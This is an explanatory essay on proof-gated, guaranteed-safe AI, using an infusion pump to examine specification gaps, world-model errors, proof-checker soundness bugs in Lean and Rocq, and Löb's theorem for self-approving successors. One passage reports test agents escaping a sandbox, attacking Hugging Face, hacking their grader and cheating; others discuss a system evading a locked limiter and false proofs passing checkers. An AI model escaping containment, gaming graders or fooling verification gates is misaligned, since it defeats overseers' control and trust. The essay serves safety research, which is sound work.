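| Applications | Physical systems such as energy networks, as well as clinical trials | Early projects run to completion, but new money goes to cybersecurity |

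ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part because ordinary AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that many of the abilities the programme meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed anyway. The proposed new demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

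The applications changed for a different reason. In April 2025 nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, were working on safety guarantees for critical uses of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had hoped these projects would show governments and companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed developers might hold back dangerous models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the assumption had proved false, and that the agency would not go ahead with a second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that an international agreement to put powerful AI behind such a gatekeeper had become less likely.

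The programme abandoned the second round before anyone had tried very hard, so the pivot doesn't show that proofs about physical systems failed. But the programme hasn't shown that they work either. It has produced theory, tools and preparatory studies, such as a project on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

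The new projects are closer to traditional verification. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Its current call for proposals, on the programme's funding page, is for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each system, which provides the empirical test of the assumptions that Fetzer asked for. Awards for the builders in the May 2026 round were £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

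Hatfield-Dodds broadly approves of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Machine learning will keep outperforming hand-written software at some tasks, and people will use it for them. Restricting AI to the role of a tool doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a trivial loop that asks it which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot, and repeats.

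### Mars landers and DNA

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI often ask for one existing machine that has been proved to behave well in the physical world. The nearest candidates have much narrower guarantees. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the parachute, the Martian wind or a defective transistor in the computer.

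One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so if software caused a fifth of those failures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent. That improvement would be worth having, but it falls far short of a proof that a spacecraft will land.

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only on provably safe systems, and they suggested applying the idea to DNA synthesisers. These machines make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds reads the proposal as requiring the machine to prove each sequence safe for humans, and objects that this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

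The scale of the calculation supports the objection. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which contained two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation also needs data on its starting state. Scientists collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped one-millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would need over a million petabytes.

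Defenders reply that one could instead prove that the machine refuses to make certain known pathogens, a much narrower property that doesn't require simulating a body. For example, the machine might reject any order that shares a run of 50 letters with a virus on a list. A prover could handle this easily because it only involves comparing two texts. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a virus missing from the list, or a customer who ordered fragments of 49 letters and joined them later.

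The defenders also point out that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, as the pump's engineers did with the limiter. This is a good answer to the claim that verification is impossible in general.

Proof works less well when the danger lies outside the system. A prover can show that a program resists a certain kind of attack, because everything relevant is in the program. To show that the program never harms anyone else's computer, the prover would need a description of every other computer, including bugs nobody has discovered. An ordinary series of requests might crash an old database somewhere else. For the pump, it is feasible to prove that its software ignores forged commands, but not that its network traffic will never disturb any other device in the hospital, unless the hospital restricts what the pump can send.

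Omohundro's side also argues that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life. Even if they do, engineers rarely calculate from those laws. They use approximations that they have measured and tested for a particular purpose. To find out how fast a patient's kidneys clear morphine, for example, a doctor would take a blood sample rather than try to predict it from the properties of electrons.

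A proof may also describe a different machine from the one a hospital has. The hospital can check the proof in minutes, but it can't easily check that the factory used the specified motor or that nobody has altered the circuit board. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, because someone who receives a proof needs good reason to think it applies to the system they have.

Physical limits can make some of these questions unnecessary. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of something as ambiguous as "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in. A pump's syringe already sets such a bound. If it holds 50 millilitres, no program can deliver more than that before someone replaces the syringe. Engineers need to know the syringe's size to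 rely on this limit, but nothing about the program.

### The right command and the wrong reading

Suppose the pump measures the amount of drug in the patient's body, c, and a fault makes the sensor report half the true value. The certificate allows a dose of up to 10 − 0.8c, but the program uses c/2 in place of c. If it always gives the largest dose allowed, each command is correct for the reading the program received, but the patient's level goes from 0 to 10, then 14, then 15.6, and settles at 16.7 units.

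An hourly limit on the volume wouldn't catch this, because it would have to permit the harmless first dose of 10 units. By the time the patient has 16.7 units in the body, the pump is giving 3.3 units an hour. That is far below the limit but too much for this patient, who should be getting 2.

The engineers can include sensor errors in the model, as they did with slow kidneys. If they assume that the sensor never reads more than 20 percent low, a reading of r means that the true amount is at most r/0.8. A dose of at most 10 − r is then safe. But when the sensor is accurate, the patient's level settles at only 8.3 units. A sensor that reads half the true value violates even this assumption.

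Ammann suggests having the system check, while it runs, whether its observations fit the model. This would expose the faulty sensor within an hour, because after the first dose the model predicts a reading of 10 and the sensor reports 5. A slow fault is harder to detect, because no model fits a patient exactly and the monitor has to tolerate small differences. If it ignores differences of up to 5 percent, a sensor that gradually loses sensitivity can let the true level reach 12 units before the alarm sounds.

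A better successor may also make harmless errors in the model harmful. Suppose the present program aims for 8 units, and a successor relieves pain better by aiming for 10. Both satisfy the certificate. In the patient whose body removes only 10 percent an hour, the level settles at 8.9 units under the old program and 11.1 under the successor. The model was just as wrong before the change, but the old program's lower target had made up for the error. A gate that approves whatever performs best within the model will tend to use up such unplanned safety margins.

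When the alarm does sound, the pump may not have enough information to choose the next dose. A reading of 5 instead of 10 could mean that the sensor is faulty, in which case the patient already has 10 units and needs a small dose. It could also mean that half the drug leaked out of the line, in which case the patient has only 5 units and needs a larger dose. No proof about the program can establish which explanation is correct, but a nurse can check the line for a leak.

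## Where have verified programs and proof checkers failed in practice?

Nobody has run a gate like the pump's in a hospital. But people have built many programs with machine-checked proofs, and a few researchers have spent months trying to break them. The researchers' bug reports are good evidence of which of the four inferences from an accepted proof to a safe patient fail in practice.

### A compression program that AI agents wrote and proved

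lean-zip is an implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, working on their own. One of its main theorems covers any file smaller than a gigabyte. If you compress the file and decompress the result, you get the original back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set another AI agent, Claude, to attack lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it saw that the code came with proofs. Claude then spent about 19 hours fuzzing the program, or running it on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to look for failures. It also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

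After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory error in the verified code. If those runs were a fair sample, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 35 million. But a determined attacker might try inputs that no fuzzer would produce.

Claude found two faults outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. If the data size stated in a file was impossibly large, the runtime could reserve too little space and write past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this fault. The theorems about lean-zip were still true of the program as Lean defines it, but the computer was running something slightly different, so inference 3 failed.

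The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It took the size listed in an archive for its contents, tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The specification left this part out and the agents had proved nothing about it, so the crash contradicted no theorem. The omission is a failure of inference 4.

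The theorem about compressing and decompressing is also weaker than it sounds. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything.

### Compilers and distributed systems

Earlier tests of verified software had similar results. CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions, and much of it has a machine-checked proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside mainstream compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool wrote random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler disagreed with the others, it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

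The wrong code that CompCert produced came from parts without proofs. Its middle stage, which has a proof, showed none of the errors that the tool found in the middle stage of every other compiler. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), add that an early 2011 version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the tool could find no wrong code, after about six years of processor time. They still recommend testing verified compilers, because a compiler's proof depends on formal definitions of the two languages it translates between, and those definitions are complicated enough to contain mistakes.

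Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The hard part of such a system is the protocol that keeps the copies consistent when computers crash or messages go missing. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none, although they found that even mature systems without proofs have many. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

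- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools pass an incorrect program, and one prevented verification.
- Two were in the specifications.

The algorithm in a system called Chapar was proved correct on the assumption that the network never loses or repeats a message. But Chapar's servers sent their updates using UDP, an internet protocol that can do both, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

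One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification did not guarantee that a server would carry out each request exactly once. A pump with the same gap in its specification could give a patient two doses if the hospital's network delivered one order twice.

Most of the 16 bugs were in short pieces of code, typically a few hundred lines, where verified and unverified parts meet. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. The study also excluded operating system and hardware faults, so it provides no evidence that either is reliable.

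### False proofs in Lean and Rocq

In all these cases the proofs themselves were genuine. In 2026 people also found errors in the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) that could make their checkers accept false proofs. Such an error is serious for a gate, because a single false proof of a contradiction is enough to approve any successor.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because a check was missing from its kernel, the small core that decides whether each proof is valid. An independent checker written in a different programming language, nanoda, also accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports.

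Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the error. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026).

nanoda did not share Lean's error. It had a different one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, and the disproof passed only because Kumar had used an older version. Another checker, lean4lean, did share Lean's error, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

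The Collatz error was one of five for which Lean's release notes or the postmortem name the people who found them:

| Fixed | Found by | Kind of error | Did other checkers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Missing check | The recommended procedure for suspect proofs was safe |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Missing check | lean4lean did; nanoda did not, but had another error |
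| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda caught both false proofs |
| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Missing check | nanoda did; lean4lean probably did not |
| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Memory corruption | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were safe |

The error Hulin found was the least worrying because, according to Lean's developers, an attacker could exploit it only with a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already be used to cheat more directly. Lean's August release fixed three more soundness errors, one of which could get past comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be intended to deceive. This brought the number of soundness errors fixed in a month to eight, at least five of which were found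 with the help of AI.

Lean's developers also replaced an old arithmetic library in the official Linux versions because bugs in the library could produce false results in rare cases. A checker that doesn't use the library would catch those results.

Two checkers are therefore better than one, but only if their errors differ. Lean's developers host a website where anyone can submit an independent kernel, since disagreements between kernels can expose bugs that running one alone would miss. Yang and colleagues compared compilers in much the same way. If two checkers have the same bug, as Lean and nanoda did in one of the August cases, comparing their results does not reveal it.

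An error can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the security company Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to review code, found that Lean's compiler and Lean's logic gave different answers to the same question about a piece of text. Lean has an optional mode in which a proof may rely on the compiler's answers, and the company used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler, so a gate that refused such assumptions would have rejected it. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory fault in about three hours and the remaining disagreement in five days.

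Fixes for some of Rocq's errors took longer. Several of these errors were in the check that recursive definitions eventually stop. A definition that never stops can lead to a contradiction. Rocq's developers had already fixed a number of errors in this check in September 2025. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher-order argument* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding another, which affects versions before 9.2, released in March 2026. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through guard checker trusts corrupted recursive tree after transport* describes one more, for which the developers had not yet adopted a proposed fix.

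A different error could leave one of Rocq's consistency checks switched off. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, a false proof that used the error showed no sign of it even in Rocq's list of the proof's assumptions, and no fix was available. Vasilev (2026) opened a report about the error for a Linux distribution on 24 August. The report was closed six weeks later, when packages of Rocq 9.3.0 fixed the problem.

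Rocq also has a separate checker that can go over finished proofs. But the project's list of critical bugs since version 8.0 includes some that remain unfixed, and at least one of these gets past both the kernel and the checker.

Such errors pose little risk to most people who use these tools, because they are trying to prove something true and are unlikely to trigger one by accident. Lean's developers point out that the three errors Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, and so matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. They therefore matter for a proof gate, whose purpose is to check such proofs.

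The Collatz error was also unusually likely to be found, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts who look hard for the mistake. If the pump's program submitted a false proof that its next version obeys the hourly limit, everyone would expect the statement to be true, so probably nobody would look for an error.

### How many failures came from Löb's theorem?

The table sorts 30 of these failures by what broke. It leaves out the arithmetic library, the older Rocq errors and the bugs in CompCert's unproved parts.

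| What broke | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | 0 | – |
| The checker or other proof tools | 15 | Eight soundness errors and a compiler mismatch in Lean; three errors in Rocq; three tool bugs in the distributed systems |
| The specification | 3 | lean-zip's archive reader; two in the distributed systems |
| The runtime or other unproved code | 12 | Lean's runtime under lean-zip; eleven in the distributed systems |
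| Self-trust | 0 | – |

These numbers mainly reflect where people looked. Checkers are at the top of the list partly because several people used strong AI models to search Lean's kernel for bugs in the same summer, and nobody searched as hard for bad specifications.

No failure came from an inconsistency in the logic of Lean or Rocq. Lean's developers describe the Collatz error as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory. The closest cases are inconsistencies that users introduce themselves. *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* mentions proofs that combined libraries whose added axioms contradicted one another, which made everything provable. It also warns about AI-generated proofs that use a placeholder for unproved steps. A gate can prevent both problems by accepting only complete proofs that use no axioms outside a fixed list, provided the listed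 axioms are consistent.

No failure came from Löb's theorem either. A faulty checker breaks inference 1, so an accepted text may not be a proof at all. The Löbian obstacle concerns inference 2, from proof to truth, and arises only when T has to justify that inference itself. The two problems are easy to confuse because both give us a reason not to trust a proof system's results about itself. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, stress that having a checker that accepts only valid proofs and having a theory that proves only truths are separate conditions. Either can hold without the other.

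Soundness errors and the Löbian obstacle also have different remedies. For soundness errors, Kang and Kim suggest repeating the check with an independent program, proving the checker correct in another theory, or keeping it small enough for people to inspect. None of these helps with the Löbian obstacle, which affects even a flawless checker as long as the theory is consistent. A soundness error leads to false approvals, whereas the obstacle leads to refusals. A gate with a soundness error might even appear to have solved the self-trust problem, because its checker could accept a "proof" of any statement, including the soundness schema.

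None of these systems needed self-trust, so the zero for self-trust doesn't show that the problem is unimportant. lean-zip's theorem is about files, CompCert's is about translated programs, and the distributed systems' theorems are about stored data and messages. None of these theorems requires inferring, inside the theory, that a statement is true because it is provable.

Each new release of Lean or Rocq is a successor to the last, but people approve it. The developer Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix for the Collatz error and suggested improvements before it went into Lean. Nobody used the old version to prove the new one sound. In Milawa, the old checker does approve the new one, but this requires only a proof that the new checker accepts no theorem the old one couldn't prove.

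Bug reports are unlikely to reveal the Löbian obstacle, because it would show up as a proof that nobody managed to write. Engineers who give up on a proof and test the program instead have no bug to report. Only one of the 30 failures, the bug that prevented verification, resembles a refusal, and it came from a problem with software libraries.

### Can ordinary software stand in for a system that chooses its successors?

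This evidence applies well to direct approval. A theorem about a dosing program is equally true whether a person or the pump's old software proposed the program. The lean-zip case is especially relevant because AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs, and the verified code held up about as well as CompCert's. The failures outside the proofs should apply too, because a pump's verified program would still depend on a runtime, a network and unproved code that connects them.

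The evidence is a worse guide to how often a gate would approve something dangerous. CompCert's developers wanted a correct compiler and weren't submitting millions of candidates to see what got through, as a system that chooses its successors might. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pump's proposals is a good program with a valid proof, and one in a million is a bad program whose false proof gets past the checker. About one approved successor in 1,000 is then bad. Once the easy improvements have run out, perhaps only one proposal in a million is good. Half of the approved successors are then bad, even though the checker is no worse than before.

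That calculation assumes that false proofs turn up by chance. A capable system could search for them, as Selsam did with OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI was using an isolated environment to test how well agents built on an unreleased model could hack. According to Kang and Kim, the agents got out by combining several unknown faults, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Before that, they had attacked the program that graded their work, and most had already got the answer by cheating.

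The agents escaped through a service that the environment's tests had treated only as a way to download software packages. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safeguards and was asking it to break into things, so we can't infer from this incident how often a pump's software would attack its own gate. The incident does show that capable agents can find faults that careful testing has missed.

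Mistakes are also easier to correct in ordinary software. lean-zip's crash did not affect the next version of lean-zip, and Lean's developers could repair their kernel because they decide what goes into the next release. If the pump's gate wrongly approves a successor that replaces the checker, the new checker may reject the engineers' repair, and they would then need a way to install it that bypasses the gate.

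## Which gap still stops approval when the others are assumed solved?

We can't rank the three difficulties from bug reports, because none of the programs in them had to approve a successor that would approve others. We can instead compare the difficulties with a thought experiment in which two of them are solved for the infusion pump's gate and the third is not.

The gate checks three kinds of successor: a dosing program that must obey the hourly limit, a new proof checker, and a designer that will use its own reasoning to write and install later versions. It receives one safe version of each kind and two dangerous ones. The hospital has switched to wider syringes that deliver about 10 percent more drug per motor step, and the engineers' model may or may not include this change.

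| Successor | Safe version | Danger missing from the written condition | Danger missing from the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing program | Stays 15 percent below the limit | Screen doesn't show whether it expects pounds or kilograms | Uses the whole limit, so it overdoses with the wider syringe |
| New checker | Faster, and accepts nothing new | Also writes to the memory that controls the motor | Accepts false proofs because of a fault in the real chip |
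| Designer | Installs only safe versions | Will install versions with the confusing screen | Will install versions that overdose with the wider syringe |

### Leaving one difficulty unsolved

Without a definition of "safe", a gate has nothing to prove and approves nothing. So suppose the engineers fall back on the best conditions they have. A dosing program must stay within the hourly limit, everything a designer installs must stay within the same limit, and a new checker must accept only what the old checker could prove.

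| Successor | Left unsolved | Safe approvals | Refusals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing program | What "safe" means | 1 | 0 | 1 (confusing screen) |
| Dosing program | Self-trust | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dosing program | World model | 1 | 0 | 1 (wider syringe) |
| New checker | What "safe" means | 1 | 0 | 1 (motor memory) |
| New checker | Self-trust | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New checker | World model | 1 | 0 | 1 (chip fault) |
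| Designer | What "safe" means | 1 | 0 | 1 (confusing screens) |
| Designer | Self-trust | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Designer | World model | 1 | 0 | 1 (wider syringe) |

A gate without self-trust does as well as a perfect one at approving a dosing program or a checker, but it rejects even the safe version of a designer. A perfect specification doesn't help with the designer, because it only improves the statement the parent has to prove, and Löb's theorem still blocks the proof.

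The false approvals also do more harm in the case of a designer. Engineers can replace a single dosing program with a confusing screen when a nurse complains, but a designer working from the same incomplete condition may install another such program every month, each with a valid proof.

A wrong model can also cause refusals if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose the engineers assumed that the syringe delivers 20 percent more than the program expects. The version that stays 15 percent below the limit would then reach 102 percent of the limit in the model, and the gate would refuse it.

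### Solving one difficulty at a time

Engineers start with all three difficulties unsolved and have to decide which to work on, so the reverse test is also useful. It assumes that only one difficulty is solved and checks whether the other two still stop approval.

| Solved | Approved dosing programs or checkers | Approved designers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 safe, 2 dangerous | None |
| Self-trust only | 1 safe, 2 dangerous | 1 safe, 2 dangerous |
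| "Safe" only | 1 safe, 1 dangerous | None |
| World model only | 1 safe, 1 dangerous | None |
| "Safe" and world model | 1 safe | None |
| All three | 1 safe | 1 safe |

The specification and the world model limit which dosing programs and checkers the gate can approve. Only self-trust stops it from approving designers. Even if the engineers perfected both the specification and the model, the gate would still reject every designer.

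But for designers, solving self-trust alone is the worst option, because the gate then approves three designers instead of none, and two of the three are dangerous. A hospital that wants a designer should therefore solve self-trust last, even though solving any other gap alone doesn't change the outcome.

Even if all three were solved, some safe programs would still be refused because they have no proof of safety in T. The hospital might not mind, because it needs only one good version at a time. Moser and colleagues also considered this easier task, in which a search program reads the code that generates the proposals and must return an improvement if the list contains one. They constructed a generator whose list contains one new candidate and otherwise only copies of the present program. The candidate behaves badly if the search picks it and well if it doesn't, so the search either picks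 a bad candidate or misses the only improvement. Therefore, no search program that always finishes can succeed with every generator.

This matters less if the engineers have the pump's software propose only programs that are easy to prove safe, though it may then have to skip some better ones.

### How much the specification covers

Whether a designer runs into the self-trust problem depends on what the engineers want the gate to prove about the designer. Suppose they require only that the motor rate never exceed R, and a limiter that no version can rewrite enforces this maximum. The parent can then prove the condition for the designer and all its descendants at once, so a proof about every future version doesn't necessarily require self-trust.

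The engineers could also restrict the designer to a fixed set of options. If the software has ten modules, and the parent has proved that four versions of each are safe in any combination, the designer can choose among 4¹⁰, or about a million, programs. The parent doesn't need to trust the designer's reasons for choosing one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that its impossibility theorem for self-modifying systems need not apply when the system has only a small, fixed set of permitted changes. But the system loses some of its capacity to improve itself, since it can't use ideas outside that set.

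Another option in the same paper is to stop the system after each change and verify the new version before it resumes, so nobody has to vouch for later versions in advance. According to the paper, the system is unavailable during verification, although a pump could keep running its old version.

Now suppose the engineers want more from the designer. It is supposed to study new drugs, work out how they interact, and treat patients in ways its parent never considered. The condition becomes:

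For every treatment b, if the designer concludes that b is safe, then b is safe.

No menu covers these treatments, and a limit on the motor can't block fatal combinations of drugs while allowing good ones. If the designer proves its conclusions in T, the parent needs T's soundness schema for statements about treatments, and the self-trust problem returns. If the designer uses some other kind of judgement, the parent has to vouch for that judgement, which is no easier.

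A stronger condition can block an approval that previously worked, for example when the engineers require proof that every program a new checker accepts is safe.

Narrow conditions therefore avoid the self-trust problem, but they have other limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that monitoring actions as they happen is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents built from language models, and the only one it found in production use. Such monitoring guarantees only one step or a short stretch of behaviour. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely. Similarly, an insulin pump that correctly blocks every risky dose may leave a patient without insulin.

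The survey also reports that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so passing verification can give false assurance. This specification gap affects narrow conditions as well as broad ones.

A gate can keep approving improvements forever without approving any designers. One of Scrivens's requirements for endless improvement is that the shares of safe proposals the gate accepts add up to infinity over time. If half of all safe proposals are dosing programs, and the gate accepts those but refuses every designer, its share stays at 50 percent and the sum is infinite. But the requirement doesn't depend on the size of the improvements, so they could all be tiny.

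### Demski's case for studying self-trust

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski argues that tiling may be the best-motivated theoretical approach to AI safety. Tiling research looks for properties that an agent would choose to keep if it could change itself. Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications, because an agent has little reason to alter a later self whose decisions it trusts.

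The argument applies even to systems that aren't supposed to modify themselves. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect working against it and have to make sure it never gets the chance. Suppose a pump scores its own performance by pain relief alone, and the hourly limit keeps its score down. The engineers can lock the limiter, but the pump could still raise its score by getting round the lock. Demski would prefer a pump designed so that it wouldn't remove the limiter even if it could.

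Demski and colleagues add that a safety property is unlikely to persist on its own. To argue that the pump will keep its limit, the engineers may need to assume that it will go on checking proofs and that its goal won't change. The argument then fails unless those properties persist too, so the researchers usually study whether a whole design persists.

They also ask when a person can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions. This question is a version of the alignment problem, and they think it may be even more important than the question of when one AI can trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a project on this question that Demski now offers through a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The project uses logical induction, a method by which a reasoner with limited time can assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. One such reasoner represents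 human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

Demski concedes that tiling results have a long way to go before they can give advice that isn't obvious. Demski also concedes that researchers might completely solve the problem of trust between AIs without learning much about when people can trust AI. Demski suspects that such a solution would mainly cover AIs whose values somebody has already specified, so it would mostly apply after the specification gap had been closed.

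Demski has also lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem and expects results about probability to be strong enough. In a comment on the same post, Demski says it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that each action is safe. So this argument for self-trust mostly supports understanding which designs are stable, and gives little support to the claim that an AI must prove its own theory sound.

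*Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a new paper on the probabilistic approach, *Communication & Trust*, which Demski considers an incremental improvement. The earlier work treated self-modification as a special class of actions that always have their intended effect. In the new paper, the agent treats any action as one that might disrupt its own computation. This is more realistic for a pump, which could crash its processor just by running the motor hard enough to make the voltage drop.

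*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also abandons exact self-verification in favor of approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It attributes the failure of self-trust, among other problems, to the lack of an accurate model of how the system processes information, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. Such a model should improve a parent's estimates, but it wouldn't let the parent approve a successor by proof, because Löb's theorem blocks the proof even when the parent knows the successor's full design.

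### A top level that never changes

A commenter on Demski's post wondered whether research could avoid the Löbian obstacle by assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed "meta level". The resulting AI could still become very powerful, but it would never rewrite the meta level. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would end up with good properties. Current deep learning fits this description fairly well, since a fixed procedure adjusts a network's weights.

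In the pump, the top level would be the gate, including the checker, T, the specification and the world model. The engineers would vouch for it once and lock it. The safe designer could then be installed, because the engineers, not the parent, would be relying on the soundness of T.

The top level has to restrict what passes through it as well as stay the same. An interpreter, which is a program that reads and runs other programs, may never change and still run anything. The top level also has no effect on programs that bypass it. If the designer can send a program to another computer in the hospital, that program runs unchecked. Whether the designer can do this depends on cables, radios and passwords, so the engineers can trust the top level only as far as their model of the hospital is accurate. This replaces part of the self-trust problem with a harder problem about the real world.

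Locking the gate also preserves its mistakes. In the table, solving self-trust alone let through two dangerous designers, and a locked gate with the same specification and world model would let them through too. The engineers can keep a key to correct the gate, but then they have to protect the key and notice the mistakes.

Demski asked the commenter how anyone could become confident that such a system wasn't fully improving itself. The commenter suggested looking for guarantees about what the system eventually converges to. Demski answered that any interesting learning system would take too long to converge, and that engineers who don't know what algorithm the training has produced can't rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The commenter replied that strong enough guarantees about the whole system would imply that any such agents were too limited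 and contained to improve themselves.

Demski's objection has an answer for the pump. The engineers don't need to know what is inside a trained network if its only output is a requested dose and every request goes through the limiter. The objection is much stronger for a system that writes software, sends messages and controls other machines, because nobody has a limiter for all of those actions.

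### Does a known repair make a problem minor?

Self-trust is probably a minor problem for the pump, since the hospital can refill a reserve of thirty theories at a routine service. Logicians already know how to get round self-trust, whereas nobody knows how to define "safe", but self-trust may still be a serious problem for other systems.

In general, though, a gap is not minor just because it has known repairs. Engineers can test a specification against examples, have experts review it, or restrict the system to a task that is easy to specify, yet the specification gap is not considered minor. These repairs are partial, and Soares and Fallenstein also describe the solutions to the self-trust problem as partial.

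A repair must suit the job without unacceptable drawbacks. Some of the endless constructions work for "never exceed the limit" but not for "deliver the dose in time", so a hospital that needed both conditions to hold forever, without human service, couldn't use them. A construction that works on paper must also be built into the product, just as a well-understood fix for key bounce must be installed before it protects anyone.

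### Does a later problem matter less?

A pump can meet the specification gap in its first version, but it meets the self-trust problem only when somebody proposes a designer. That is a reason to work on specifications first, since a hospital whose first pump kills patients won't get as far as designers. It doesn't show that self-trust is less important. The value of starting work on a problem now is roughly:

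Number affected × (risk if work starts later − risk if work starts now)

Suppose early work on specifications would reduce the risk of a serious failure from 20 to 10 percent for 100 pumps. It would prevent 10 failures on average. Now suppose early work on self-trust would reduce the risk only from 5 to 4.9 percent, but for 100,000 pumps ten years from now. It would prevent 100 failures on average. But if later engineers could solve the self-trust problem just as well without a head start, the early work would prevent none.

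People who disagree about self-trust mostly disagree about that difference in risk. Christiano, in an essay on Arbital, puts it close to zero, arguing that a human-level AI could do the work when it was needed. Soares and Fallenstein reply that people can't safely hand any problem in AI safety to a system that has a reason to deceive them. They also think it risky to delegate a task before understanding it. Someone who doesn't know probability theory, for example, can't ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, only for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and would have trouble telling whether the answer was any good.

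A proof gate gives Christiano's side an extra argument. If the engineers reach the self-trust problem unprepared, the gate refuses the designer, and they can see the refusal and start work on the problem then. But if rival hospitals are already using designers, the engineers may be under pressure to bypass the gate, or to add the soundness schema to T in a form that makes T inconsistent. Either way, a designer that the gate would have refused would be wrongly approved.

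### What each side has to assume

Someone who considers self-trust a minor obstacle needs only one of these assumptions to hold:

- A fixed part of the system can enforce everything that matters, and nothing can get round it.
- The system will replace its gate few enough times for a reserve of theories to last, or people will be there to refill it.
- The builders will accept good estimates in place of proofs.

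Anyone who considers it essential to a proof gate has to assume that all three are false. That assumption is unlikely to hold for an infusion pump, but it fits the system Fallenstein had in mind in 2013, which would rewrite itself billions of times and act far beyond human supervision.

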